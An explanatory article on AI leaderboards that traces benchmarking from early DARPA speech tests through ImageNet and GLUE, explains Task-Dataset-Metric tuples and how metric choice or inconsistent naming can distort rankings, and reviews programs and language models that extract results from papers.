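# Leaderboards as measures of AI progress: Task-Dataset-Metric tuples, what they reveal and what they hide

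## What a leaderboard is and where the practice came from

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on the same test. Each row, or entry, lists a model or system and its score, and the best score so far is called the "state of the art", usually shortened to SOTA. Leaderboards exist for tasks as different as reading handwriting, finding names in news reports and repairing software. Hou, Jochim and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards*, write that leaderboards help researchers find earlier work that allows a fair comparison with a new method and pick strong baselines, the existing methods that the new one has to beat. Company executives quote their models' scores to shareholders, and outsiders often read a string of new records as a sign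 of how fast AI is progressing.

### How a model gets its score

MNIST, a dataset from 1998, consists of small grey images of single handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit from 0 to 9. The images are divided into a training set and a test set that is kept out of training. To build a model, developers run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on the training images mostly match the labels. The finished model then receives the test images without their labels, and a scoring program compares its answers with the correct ones.

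The metric is the rule that turns those comparisons into a number. For MNIST it is accuracy, the share of test images that the model reads correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87%. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, that is about 13 mistakes. The test items and the metric together make a benchmark, and sorting the models by score makes the leaderboard.

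Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error of a model *f* on a test set *D* as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *x* is a test item, *y* its right answer, and ℓ the penalty for the model's answer, which in the simplest case is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. This number describes only the items in the test set. A developer usually wants to know the expected error, which is how often the model would be wrong across all the items of that kind it could meet. The test-set error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test items played no part in shaping the model, are independent random draws from a single population, and are numerous enough for chance variation to average out. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but the error margins are then wider.

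### How shared tests became the normal way to compare methods

Testing different methods on the same data is an old idea. Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in his 1959 PhD thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice became standard much later, mainly because research funders had stopped trusting researchers' claims.

In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the large American investment in machine translation. He concluded that the glamour of linguistic theories had deceived researchers, who had produced little actual translation. The statistician Donoho, following the linguist Mark Liberman, credits Pierce with reducing American research on machine translation to almost nothing for decades. The research recovered when a team at IBM obtained Canadian government records in both English and French and began to make measurable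 progress on them. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had adopted the method for translation research in general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA.

Liberman calls the arrangement the Common Task Framework. Donoho lists its ingredients as a public training set, enrolled competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on test data hidden from them and reports the score automatically.

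The surviving instructions for one of the first DARPA speech tests already contain many of the problems that appeared later. Pallett wrote *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* for two teams, one at Carnegie Mellon University and one at the company BBN. Texas Instruments had recorded the speech, and about half of the material was for training. The test consisted of 100 recorded sentences, reduced from a planned 1,200 to save processing time. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right without adding or dropping any. Scoring this way required transcription conventions, such as writing "it's" as IT+S and treating HONG-KONG as one word but BERING STRAIT as two. Each team could use its own scoring software if it followed the rules.

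Pallett forbade the teams to tune their systems by repeatedly running them on the test sentences. But he allowed exceptions for trying out different grammars, algorithms and system designs. He conceded that these were so many that the teams were in effect training on the test material, which would limit its future use. Both teams also had the full list of sentences that the test came from, and some of their systems' grammars had been fitted to that list.

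DARPA persisted, and organised most of its speech and language research this way from 1987 on. Liberman's abstract for a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) explains why researchers came to accept the approach. The tests began as a guard against fraud but turned out to be a very good way to share techniques. They also lowered the barriers to entry, since a newcomer with a good idea needed only the data and a score. Donoho adds that automatic judging lets large numbers of people compete without arguing over who won. In Liberman's experience, error rates fell by a steady percentage each year towards some lower limit, mostly through many small improvements, and even a 1% gain could be cause for celebration.

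Machine learning outside speech and language developed in a similar but looser way. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online in what became the UCI repository. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that researchers had long split their data into training and test parts, but that it was new for everybody to reuse the same split datasets as benchmarks. Nobody oversaw how researchers used them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that this practice fits the theory badly. According to statistics textbooks, the test set should be locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks worked even though they should not have.

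Some statisticians had a more basic objection to judging models by how well they predict. When Leo Breiman urged his colleagues to do so, Sir David Cox replied that predictive success is not the primary basis for choosing a model, and that formal methods of choice are suspect if they ignore the broader aims of the work. Machine learning adopted Breiman's standard. By 2020, three large language-processing conferences were hosting 67 shared tasks between them, according to *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021).

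People usually cite ImageNet to show the value of this practice. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest, first held in 2010, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. It followed a much smaller contest, PASCAL VOC, which had fewer than 20,000 images, while ImageNet's had 1.46 million in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The organisers collected new photographs for the test and released them without labels. Teams ran their models on them and uploaded the predictions to a server that held the answers, and everyone learned the results when the contest closed.

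The metric was top-5 error. A model made five guesses per photograph, and the answer counted as right if the official label was among them. The organisers allowed five guesses because many photographs show more than one thing, but the rule can produce odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A model that guesses the breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is marked right, while one that guesses the two other sizes of schnauzer, a terrier and two objects that could plausibly be in the background is marked wrong.

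In 2012 only one team entered a deep learning model, a neural network with many layers. The model, AlexNet, had an error of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had championed such networks for years, later said that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned them until that contest. This is a clear case of a leaderboard settling an argument. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error on the same task at about 5%.

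In 2018, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) gave language research a comparable focus. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the tasks, the test answers had never been public. Researchers ran their systems on all nine and uploaded the output to a website, which scored each task and ranked the systems by their average score. A task with 146 test items counted as much in that average as one with 391,000. Unlike on ImageNet, where first place meant the lowest error on one task, a system could lead GLUE without being the best at any of the nine.

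### Four sources of scores

Leaderboards that look much alike can differ in who produces the scores, which determines what a reader has to take on trust.

Some tables collect their scores from research papers, including those on NLP-progress, a volunteer project for language research, and formerly those on the larger site Papers with Code. Anyone may propose a row. Under the rules in NLP-progress' *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, results should come from published papers, with exceptions for influential preprints, and the best result should be at the top of the table. The rules don't require anyone to rerun the model. One table covers named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations, on the CoNLL 2003 set of news reports. The top row in NLP-progress' *Named entity recognition* lists ACE + document-context with an F1 of 94.6 and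 links to a 2021 paper and its code. F1 is a metric that combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names that the system found.

A second group of leaderboards scores submissions against a test set whose answers the entrants do not have. ImageNet is one example, and a typical row would read "AlexNet, top-5 error 16.4%, 2012". *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) describes a further safeguard on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants can follow a public ranking throughout the contest, but the final order depends on a separate test set that the organisers use only once. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software, also ranks submissions, but its tests are less secret. The model does not see the tests that will check its repair, but anyone can download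 them. Entrants to these leaderboards no longer score their own work, though they still choose how to run the model and which attempt to submit.

Other operators run every model themselves. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, give the Open LLM Leaderboard as an early example for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It was meant to test any model on exactly the same questions in the same order. Each row listed a model's name and its results on several benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Outsiders could propose models. HELM, maintained by a Stanford research centre, takes no public submissions, and its staff choose the models. Sayed and Schuldt worry that smaller laboratories may struggle to be fairly represented on closed leaderboards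 like this. The company Artificial Analysis also tests models itself. Testing every model under the same conditions removes one large source of doubt, but it is expensive, and the operator's choices of benchmarks and settings affect every row.

The last kind has no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A formula similar to the one used to rate chess players turns the votes into ratings, and each row of the table gives a model's name, rating and rank. Such a table can cover requests that no fixed test anticipates, but its ratings reflect which replies visitors preferred, and those may not be the correct ones.

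### What a higher place would have to show

A system called LUKE ranks second in the CoNLL table, with an F1 of 94.3. ACE leads it by 0.3 points. Does that mean ACE is better at finding names? More generally, what must be true for a higher rank to show a real gain in capability?

Freiesleben and Zezulka break the inference into steps, using ImageNet as their example. First, a model with a lower error on the test photographs should also have a lower error on new photographs of the same sort. Second, it should keep that advantage on other collections of images. Third, the 1,000 categories, the single label per picture and the top-5 rule should together fairly represent what people mean by recognising images. Each step needs its own evidence, and failure at any step can invalidate the conclusion.

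ImageNet's ranking of models has held up well. Hardt reports that models which did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other datasets. Researchers even built a dataset called ImageNot, deliberately unlike ImageNet in everything but size, and when they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores. But every model in that comparison was trained on the same images. Today's language models are trained on vast collections of web pages, and the people who test them generally cannot tell what that data included. As Hardt says, a worse model may therefore score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test.

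## The Task-Dataset-Metric tuple

Anyone who knows the ImageNet contest can understand the row "AlexNet, top-5 error 16.4%, 2012", but people who collect thousands of results from unrelated papers need a fixed way to describe each one so that it goes in the right table. They usually record its task, dataset and metric. The task is the kind of work, such as image classification. The dataset is the particular collection of items, such as ImageNet. The metric is the scoring rule, such as top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess matches the official label. Together these make a Task-Dataset-Metric (TDM) tuple. In mathematics, a tuple is an ordered list.

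Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, present a program that extracts results from papers, and they take the scheme from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who described machine learning in terms of a task, a metric and a dataset. Their example is the 2019 paper that introduced EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks. Three of its results look like this:

| Task | Dataset | Metric | Model | Score |
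|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy | EfficientNet-B7 | 97.1% |
| Image classification | Stanford Cars | Accuracy | EfficientNet | 94.7% |

The paper therefore belongs on three leaderboards. Its 97.1% is not an improvement on its 84.4%, because both scores come from the same model on the same images, with five guesses allowed per image for the first score and one for the second. It is normal for a paper to belong on several leaderboards. Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2023), in *ORKG-Leaderboards*, counted roughly four Task-Dataset-Metric triples per paper in a large collection of AI papers.

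### Entries, leaderboards and records

A full entry needs a few more fields. It can be written as

$$e_i = (t_i, d_i, m_i, s_i, f_i, r_i, \tau_i)$$

where the letters stand for task, dataset, metric, score, model, source (usually a paper) and date. A leaderboard is the set of all entries that share the same task, dataset and metric, sorted by score with the best at the top.

The best score is the highest for accuracy but the lowest for an error rate, so whoever builds the table has to know which way the metric runs. A table sorted the wrong way would show its worst model as the state of the art. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results that includes a field for the metric's direction. It gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic language and poor on a coding test. People do get the direction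 wrong. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Papers with Code data had 662 metrics with a clear direction and 87 that seemed to run one way on some benchmarks and the opposite way on others.

For a metric where higher is better, the state of the art on a leaderboard at date *T* is

$$S(T) = \max \{\, s_i : \tau_i \le T \,\}$$

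that is, the best score dated *T* or earlier. For an error rate, the minimum replaces the maximum.

A curve like this is a running maximum. Each new entry either beats the old record and raises the curve or leaves it where it was. The curve can fall only if somebody deletes or corrects an old entry. Suppose five papers appear in turn with scores of 80, 84, 79, 82 and 85. The state of the art goes 80, 84, 84, 84, 85. The third and fourth papers don't change the curve, and they wouldn't have changed it if they had scored 20. So the curve rises partly because of how it is defined, and it doesn't show what a typical model scores.

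Ott and colleagues draw the record as a line and add a dot for every other result, which shows the spread better. But even the dots favour better results. Hou and colleagues kept only the best result from each paper when they built their leaderboards, and so did Kardas and colleagues. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, found that most work of this kind does the same. If a paper tests two methods, usually only the stronger one appears, and negative results are left out. But someone deciding whether a neural network is worth its cost would like to see how an old and cheap method did on the same data. Ott and colleagues add that a model below the record may be easier to interpret, need fewer resources or show less bias.

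The definition also covers only recorded scores. Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 papers that cited any of 20 datasets, and estimated that about 291 papers in all had set a record on one of these datasets. Papers with Code listed 95 of them, about a third, so a paper could easily beat the listed state of the art and still fall short of the real one. The estimate of 291 is rough because the sample contained only 14 record-setting papers, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

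### What a reader can do with it

The tuple makes results searchable. A researcher who wants to work on named entity recognition can look up the task, see which datasets people use for it, and find the papers behind the scores. It also shows which numbers are candidates for comparison: two scores that differ in any of the three fields answer different questions. (Two scores that agree in all three may still come from different test conditions, which the tuple does not record.)

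Perhaps the most practical benefit of a shared results table is that outsiders can check a paper's baseline. Kardas and colleagues cite a count of ten papers on language modelling submitted in 2018 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Each compared its new method with the best existing one, but the scores they gave for the existing method differed by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A weak baseline makes a new method look much better, and a reviewer with a shared table can spot one at once.

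A leaderboard depends on other people having used the same triple, and often they haven't. First place means very little when there are only two entries. Hou and colleagues found 168 leaderboards in the language-processing results they collected, and only 77 of them had entries from five or more papers. Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language with at least one result, but only 51% had results from three or more points in time.

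### How the metric can reverse the ranking

The choice of metric can decide which model ranks first. On a test of 1,000 medical scans, 50 of which show a tumour, Model A answers "no tumour" every time. Model B finds 40 of the 50 tumours but also raises 60 false alarms. Model A ranks first on accuracy (95% to 93%), but Model B ranks first on recall, the share of tumours found (80% to 0%).

| | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms | Healthy scans cleared | Accuracy | F1 |
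|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 60 | 890 | 93.0% | 0.53 |

On accuracy, A wins without having looked at a single scan. F1, the metric of the CoNLL table, reverses the order. It combines precision (40 of B's 100 alarms are right) with recall (B finds 40 of the 50 tumours) and ignores the healthy scans that a model clears:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}} = \frac{80}{80 + 60 + 10} \approx 0.53$$

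Whether accuracy is the wrong metric here depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 70. If a missed tumour were no worse than a false alarm, A would be the better model. B becomes better once a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Nearly everybody would accept that for tumours, but they might not for some other problem, and neither metric takes into account how much harm each kind of mistake does.

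F1 depends on which class counts as "positive", which *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) lists among the metric's weaknesses. If the organisers of the same test had defined the task as finding healthy scans, A's F1 would be 0.97 and B's 0.96, putting A ahead again even though no answer had changed. One alternative is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts and treats both classes alike. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. B scores 0.54, while the formula is undefined for A, which never raises an alarm, so A gets 0 by convention.

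### Which metrics researchers used

Blagec and colleagues examined how researchers chose metrics, using a mid-2020 snapshot of Papers with Code that contained 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets, followed by precision at 16% and the family of measures that includes F1 at 13%. The Matthews coefficient did not appear at all. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets, and where that metric was accuracy, a reader could not notice a model like A.

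Language tasks fared no better. In a follow-up, *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) examined 491 language datasets from the same snapshot. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, was used for 61.1% of them, and for 80.2% of those it was the only metric. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a model's text also occur in a human reference text, so a translation loses points for using a good synonym. METEOR, introduced in 2005, accepts synonyms and agrees better with human judges in several comparisons, but it was used for 7.9% of the datasets.

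These shares describe what volunteers had copied onto the site, and some of the papers probably reported other metrics that nobody entered. The figures also predate today's chatbots. Still, they show how strongly habit influenced which metrics the tables used. Once a leaderboard uses BLEU, a new paper has to report BLEU to appear on it.

### Names that split and names that merge

Software that groups entries by tuple compares names, which researchers use inconsistently. The 2020 snapshot contained 812 different metric names, which Blagec and colleagues manually reduced to 187 metrics. F1 alone appeared under 63 names, including "F-Measure" and "H-Mean". They could not match 271 of the entries, such as "All" and "Test", to any metric. Some contributors had entered the name of a dataset in the metric field.

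A leaderboard can split in two when papers use different names for the same thing. Suppose the table for "F1" has a top score of 90, and a new paper reports 92 under "F-score". The software creates a second table containing only the new result, and the first table still shows 90 as the state of the art. Task and dataset names cause the same problem. Hou and colleagues had to match "Name Tagging" to named entity recognition, and Kardas and colleagues treat "SST-2", "binary" and "polarity" as possible signs of the same film review dataset.

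Names that are too coarse do the opposite damage, because they put different tests into one table. Perplexity is a good example. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}/N}$$

where ℒ is the model's total prediction error on a text and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs measure the length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. Batzner and colleagues give both values for the model Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Lower is better, so a careless table would show a large improvement although the model and its predictions are the same. ROUGE, a group of metrics for summaries, has similar problems, since papers often fail to mention which variant they used.

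Dataset names can also be too coarse. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The score came from the company Artificial Analysis, which tested the model on MATH-500, a smaller selection from that collection. A model with a lower score on the full collection might be just as good.

Most remedies replace free text with a fixed list. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*, sorted the tasks on Papers with Code into a hierarchy, which took two experts several months. Some tasks needed two places in the hierarchy, such as answering questions about a picture, which belongs under both vision and language. Any such list also needs updating because, as Timmer and colleagues note, fields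 split and merge. Reuel and colleagues go further, giving every score a five-level path: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the part of it, and the metric. They also map variants such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to one identifier, because inconsistent model names split records too.

Current practice is looser. In February 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, launched a system in which benchmark datasets carry their own leaderboards (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). The instructions in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* require each entry to have a dataset, a task and a value, while the date and source are optional. The format has no separate field for the metric. The meaning of "task" has also changed. In the instructions' example, the dataset is GPQA, a set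 of hard science questions, the task is "gpqa_diamond", a subset of those questions, and nothing in the entry identifies the kind of work.

### When one field stands in for another

When people shorten the tuple in conversation, they usually claim more than the full tuple would. "State of the art in image classification", for example, leaves out the dataset. EfficientNet's image classification accuracy is 84.4% on ImageNet and 94.7% on Stanford Cars, and a model could hold the record on one and be mediocre on the other. In the CoNLL table, ACE leads LUKE at finding names in news reports. Readers who want to find names in hospital notes or old letters would need a different leaderboard, which may not exist.

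The next shortening turns the task into an ability. "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH-500" becomes "GPT-5 has mastered mathematics", although the score covers only problems with a known answer that a program can check. Showing that a test measures the ability in its name requires evidence from outside the table. The ability may also include work that no leaderboard covers. Ott and colleagues mention their earlier study comparing the medical benchmarks then available with what clinicians wanted AI to do. Help with documentation and administration was among the clinicians' most urgent wishes, but no benchmark existed for it, so a model could have topped every medical leaderboard of the time without being tested on that work.

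## How results get from papers into leaderboards

Researchers usually publish a new score in a table in their paper, next to older scores and laid out for human readers. To add the score to a leaderboard compiled from papers, somebody has to find the table, work out which task, dataset and metric each number belongs to, and copy the number. Volunteers used to do all of this by hand. Programs began to help in 2019, and language models can now do most of it.

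### Papers with Code and its volunteers

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018. DevClass reports that it began as a hub for new machine learning papers that came with source code. It soon added leaderboards, and in February 2019 Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* reported more than 500 of them, along with over 950 tasks and 8,500 papers with code. In December 2019 the site joined Facebook AI, the company's research division, and the founders said this would "further accelerate our growth". In April 2020 Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* still described it as a free, community-driven resource.

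In practice, users filled in the tables. A volunteer could open a paper on the site's labelling page and enter its results. Volunteers tend to enter the results that interest them, so the gaps are not random. In *Efficient Performance Tracking*, Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024) checked the site's entry for a 2018 paper that reported one system's results on six datasets. Four of the tests involved finding names in English, German, Spanish and Dutch text, and the other two involved splitting sentences into phrases and labelling parts of speech. The site had none of the German, Spanish and Dutch scores, and it listed the phrase-splitting score under the wrong dataset. At most two of the six results were listed correctly, and a reader looking for the best German system would not have found this one. One paper is weak evidence, but this case is consistent with the estimate by Ott and colleagues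 that the site listed only about a third of record-setting papers.

### Programs that read results tables

In 2019, Hou and colleagues at IBM built TDMS-IE, the first program to extract complete results from papers. To train and test it, they used papers whose results were already listed on NLP-progress. The resulting dataset, NLP-TDMS, has 332 papers and 848 results. Most of their experiments used only the 77 leaderboards with at least five papers, and the program could choose only from those.

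The program's language model could process at most 512 tokens at a time, too few for a whole paper. The program therefore built a digest from the title, the abstract, sentences that seemed to describe the experiments, and the captions and column headings of the tables. It paired the digest with each of the 77 tuples and estimated whether the text implied that tuple. Hou and colleagues borrowed this method from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A paper that belonged on two leaderboards gave the program two positive training examples and 75 negative ones. From many such examples it could learn, for instance, that "Rg-2" in a table heading probably means the metric ROUGE-2.

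To find the score, the program considered only numbers in bold, since authors often bold their best result. A second model estimated how well the caption and column headings around each bold number matched the dataset and metric. The program then took the number with the best match as the score.

Bold type was an unreliable clue. Hou and colleagues checked ten papers by hand and found that only 18 of 23 leaderboard results were in bold. Some authors also bolded a competitor's number when it was the best in the column, and the program then credited it to the wrong paper. With PDF files, the program also often failed to match headings to numbers.

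In a trial on 3,855 papers from language-processing conferences, the program fell far short of producing a working leaderboard. Hou and colleagues checked the ten papers it matched most confidently to each of ten leaderboards. Just under half of these 100 papers belonged on the leaderboard they were matched to, and only five had the correct score. Most of the wrongly matched papers were about the right task but used another dataset. A paper on translating English into German, for example, could end up on the leaderboard for English into French.

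Kardas and colleagues, who included both founders of Papers with Code, published AxCell a year later. It avoids PDFs and reads LaTeX source, the code in which most machine learning authors write their papers and which marks every table cell explicitly. AxCell works in five steps:

1. It sorts the tables into those with main results, those with ablations (comparisons of different versions of the authors' own method) and those with neither.
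2. It labels each cell that isn't a number as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a model from earlier work, or something else. To do so it looks up where the paper's text mentions the cell's content. It hides the name itself while reading those passages, so that it can't simply memorise famous names.
3. For each number, it collects clues from the same row and column, the caption, the passages that discuss the table, the abstract and the rest of the paper.
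4. It uses the clues to estimate which leaderboard the number belongs to.
5. It discards numbers for other people's models and numbers it can't place with enough confidence. If several are left for one leaderboard, it keeps the best.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(y_k \mid E) \propto P(y_k) \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(e_j \mid y_k)$$

Here *y*ₖ means that the number belongs to leaderboard *k*, and *E* is the set of clues *e*₁ to *e*ₘ. The program starts with how likely that leaderboard is in general and multiplies this by how likely each clue would be if the number belonged there. A clue that fits many datasets gets little weight. If the word "English" occurs in the names of twenty datasets, it gets a twentieth of the weight of a word that occurs in only one. The formula also allows for accidental clues, such as a dataset that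 the authors mention only in passing, and it estimates from training papers how often these occur in each part of a paper. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the clues are independent, but they aren't, since a dataset named in the caption is usually named in the text too.

Kardas and colleagues compared both programs on those NLP-TDMS papers for which they could get the LaTeX source. The figures are F1 scores out of 100:

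| What had to be right | TDMS-IE | AxCell |
|---|---|---|
| Task, dataset and metric | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Task, dataset, metric and score | 7.5 | 25.8 |

The programs were about equally good at identifying which leaderboards a paper belonged on. Finding the score was much harder, partly because test papers contained an average of 47 candidate scores each. AxCell more than tripled the older program's result, but nearly three quarters of its complete records still contained an error.

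AxCell was too inaccurate to run a leaderboard on its own, so Papers with Code used it as an assistant. When a user selected a number in a table, AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards for it. In a test with a hand-made list of synonyms, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of speech recognition results and 97% of results on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image. The test was easier than real use because people had already labelled the tables correctly, but choosing from five suggestions is still much quicker than searching through thousands of leaderboards, and the user catches the mistakes.

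### What language models can do now

Existing data was too incomplete to test newer methods fairly. If a program found a German score that the volunteers had missed, the test would count it as an error. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore built a dataset called SciLead by going through 43 language-processing papers by hand and recording the best result from each paper's own methods for every combination of task, dataset and metric.

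The researchers' own system searches a paper for relevant passages, gives these and the tables to a general-purpose language model, and instructs it to list the best results. It then instructs the model to match the names to a list of known tasks, datasets and metrics. With GPT-4 Turbo, the system reached an F1 of 55.3 for complete records, compared with 19.3 for AxCell. When the researchers removed some names from the list to better reflect real use, where new benchmarks keep appearing, the score with GPT-4 Turbo fell to 40.1.

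The score was again the weakest part. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of about 91 for tasks, 89 for datasets and 87 for metrics, but 69 for scores. Şahinuç and colleagues conclude that the models find the separate items well but have trouble combining them. However, a rough calculation suggests that errors in the separate items could explain the low combined result. Multiplying the four figures as if they were independent probabilities gives 49%, slightly less than the system achieved.

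Şahinuç and colleagues also examined 58 score errors from the five papers on which GPT-4 Turbo did worst. In 19 cases, the model took a number from the wrong table or confused the test set with the development set, which researchers use for tuning. Material in the appendix caused another 18 errors, and the model missed the score in the other 21 cases.

Some errors in matching names were potentially worse. The models sometimes mistook the English part of the CoNLL 2003 news reports for the German part. The system from the 2018 paper scored 91.64 on the English part and 79.43 on the German. If its English score were entered on the German leaderboard, it would look like an advance of about 12 points.

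*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) set a harder task on the same 43 papers. A program had to extract every result in the tables and record which data the model was trained on and the result's role in the paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest when the programs were given a list of the possible names, with an F1 of 48.9. Without the list, OpenAI's o4-mini led with 30.0. But Gemini extracted the numbers themselves with an F1 of nearly 93, and its mistakes were mostly in identifying what they measured.

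These models are from 2025, but by November 2026 copying numbers was no longer a problem, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026). The leaderboard covers models that learn from networks, such as molecules or papers linked by citations. Ritzert had six language models extract the results of ten papers. Leaving out one dataset with confusing units, Ritzert found different values for the same result in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons between models.

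The six language models did not all extract the same rows. One table included methods such as "LINKX Minibatch", which trains the model LINKX on small portions of the network at a time. Three extracted these as separate methods, and the other three skipped them, apparently as ablations. Ritzert thinks they belong on the leaderboard but concedes they are easy to mistake for ablations.

In a hand check of ten papers, Ritzert's program had a precision of 99.2% but a recall of only 63.9%, so it missed more than a third of the results it should have found. Ten papers is a small sample, and the precision figure excludes some rows already known to be incompatible. The imbalance is deliberate, since the program rejects a result if matching test conditions cannot be confirmed. Missing a result is probably less harmful to a leaderboard than misplacing one. A missing result can leave the record too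 low until somebody adds it, but a result in the wrong table can stay at the top for years and make valid new results look worse.

Extracting results also takes less computing power than it used to. Ritzert used a small, freely available model on two graphics cards and processed about 20 papers an hour. By 15 October 2026, the leaderboard had 27,723 results from 885 papers in one branch of machine learning, compared with 32,209 results in all of Papers with Code in mid-2020. Ritzert's total is slightly inflated by comparison because the program also records baselines. Even so, one researcher can now maintain a collection that used to need a community. If authors published their results in a common file format, like the one proposed in *Every Eval Ever*, most of this extraction would be unnecessary.

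### What is lost by keeping only the best result

SciLead and MetaLead, the dataset that Timmer, Bölücü and Wan built, cover the same 43 papers. SciLead follows the usual rule of keeping each paper's best result per leaderboard, and has 295 records. MetaLead has 3,568, about twelve times as many:

| Kind of result in MetaLead | Records |
|---|---|
| Baselines | 1,919 |
| Proposed methods | 809 |
| Variations of proposed methods | 840 |
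| Total | 3,568 |

Even this total omits results that appear only in graphs. More than half of the records are baselines, which a table of best results leaves out. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan give the example of finding names in text. A normal leaderboard would show the best results of two papers, with F1 scores of 91.62 and 90.32. MetaLead also shows a baseline that scored 90.20 and may be cheaper to run.

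Recorded baselines also let readers check papers against each other, which a table of only the best results would not. Ritzert found that 67.1% of papers reported a significantly worse score for at least one baseline than an earlier paper had.

The rule also adds to publication bias, the tendency of successful experiments to get published more often than failed ones. Suppose ten teams try adding the same new component to their models. It helps three and harms seven, and all ten teams report this honestly in their papers. The leaderboard lists the three successful models with the component and the other seven without it, because those seven did better that way. A reader sees three strong models that use the component and no sign that it usually fails. An eleventh team may then spend months rediscovering the failures that seven teams already reported.

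Recording every result would solve this problem for published experiments, but leaderboards would still miss failed experiments that authors left out of their papers.

Complete tables are hard to read. The average paper has 7 records in SciLead and 83 in MetaLead. The number of leaderboards rises from 27 to 283, partly because MetaLead separates results by training data and accepts leaderboards of any size. Timmer and colleagues had already warned in their position paper that complete tables would demand more of readers and of language models, many of which could not produce such long output.

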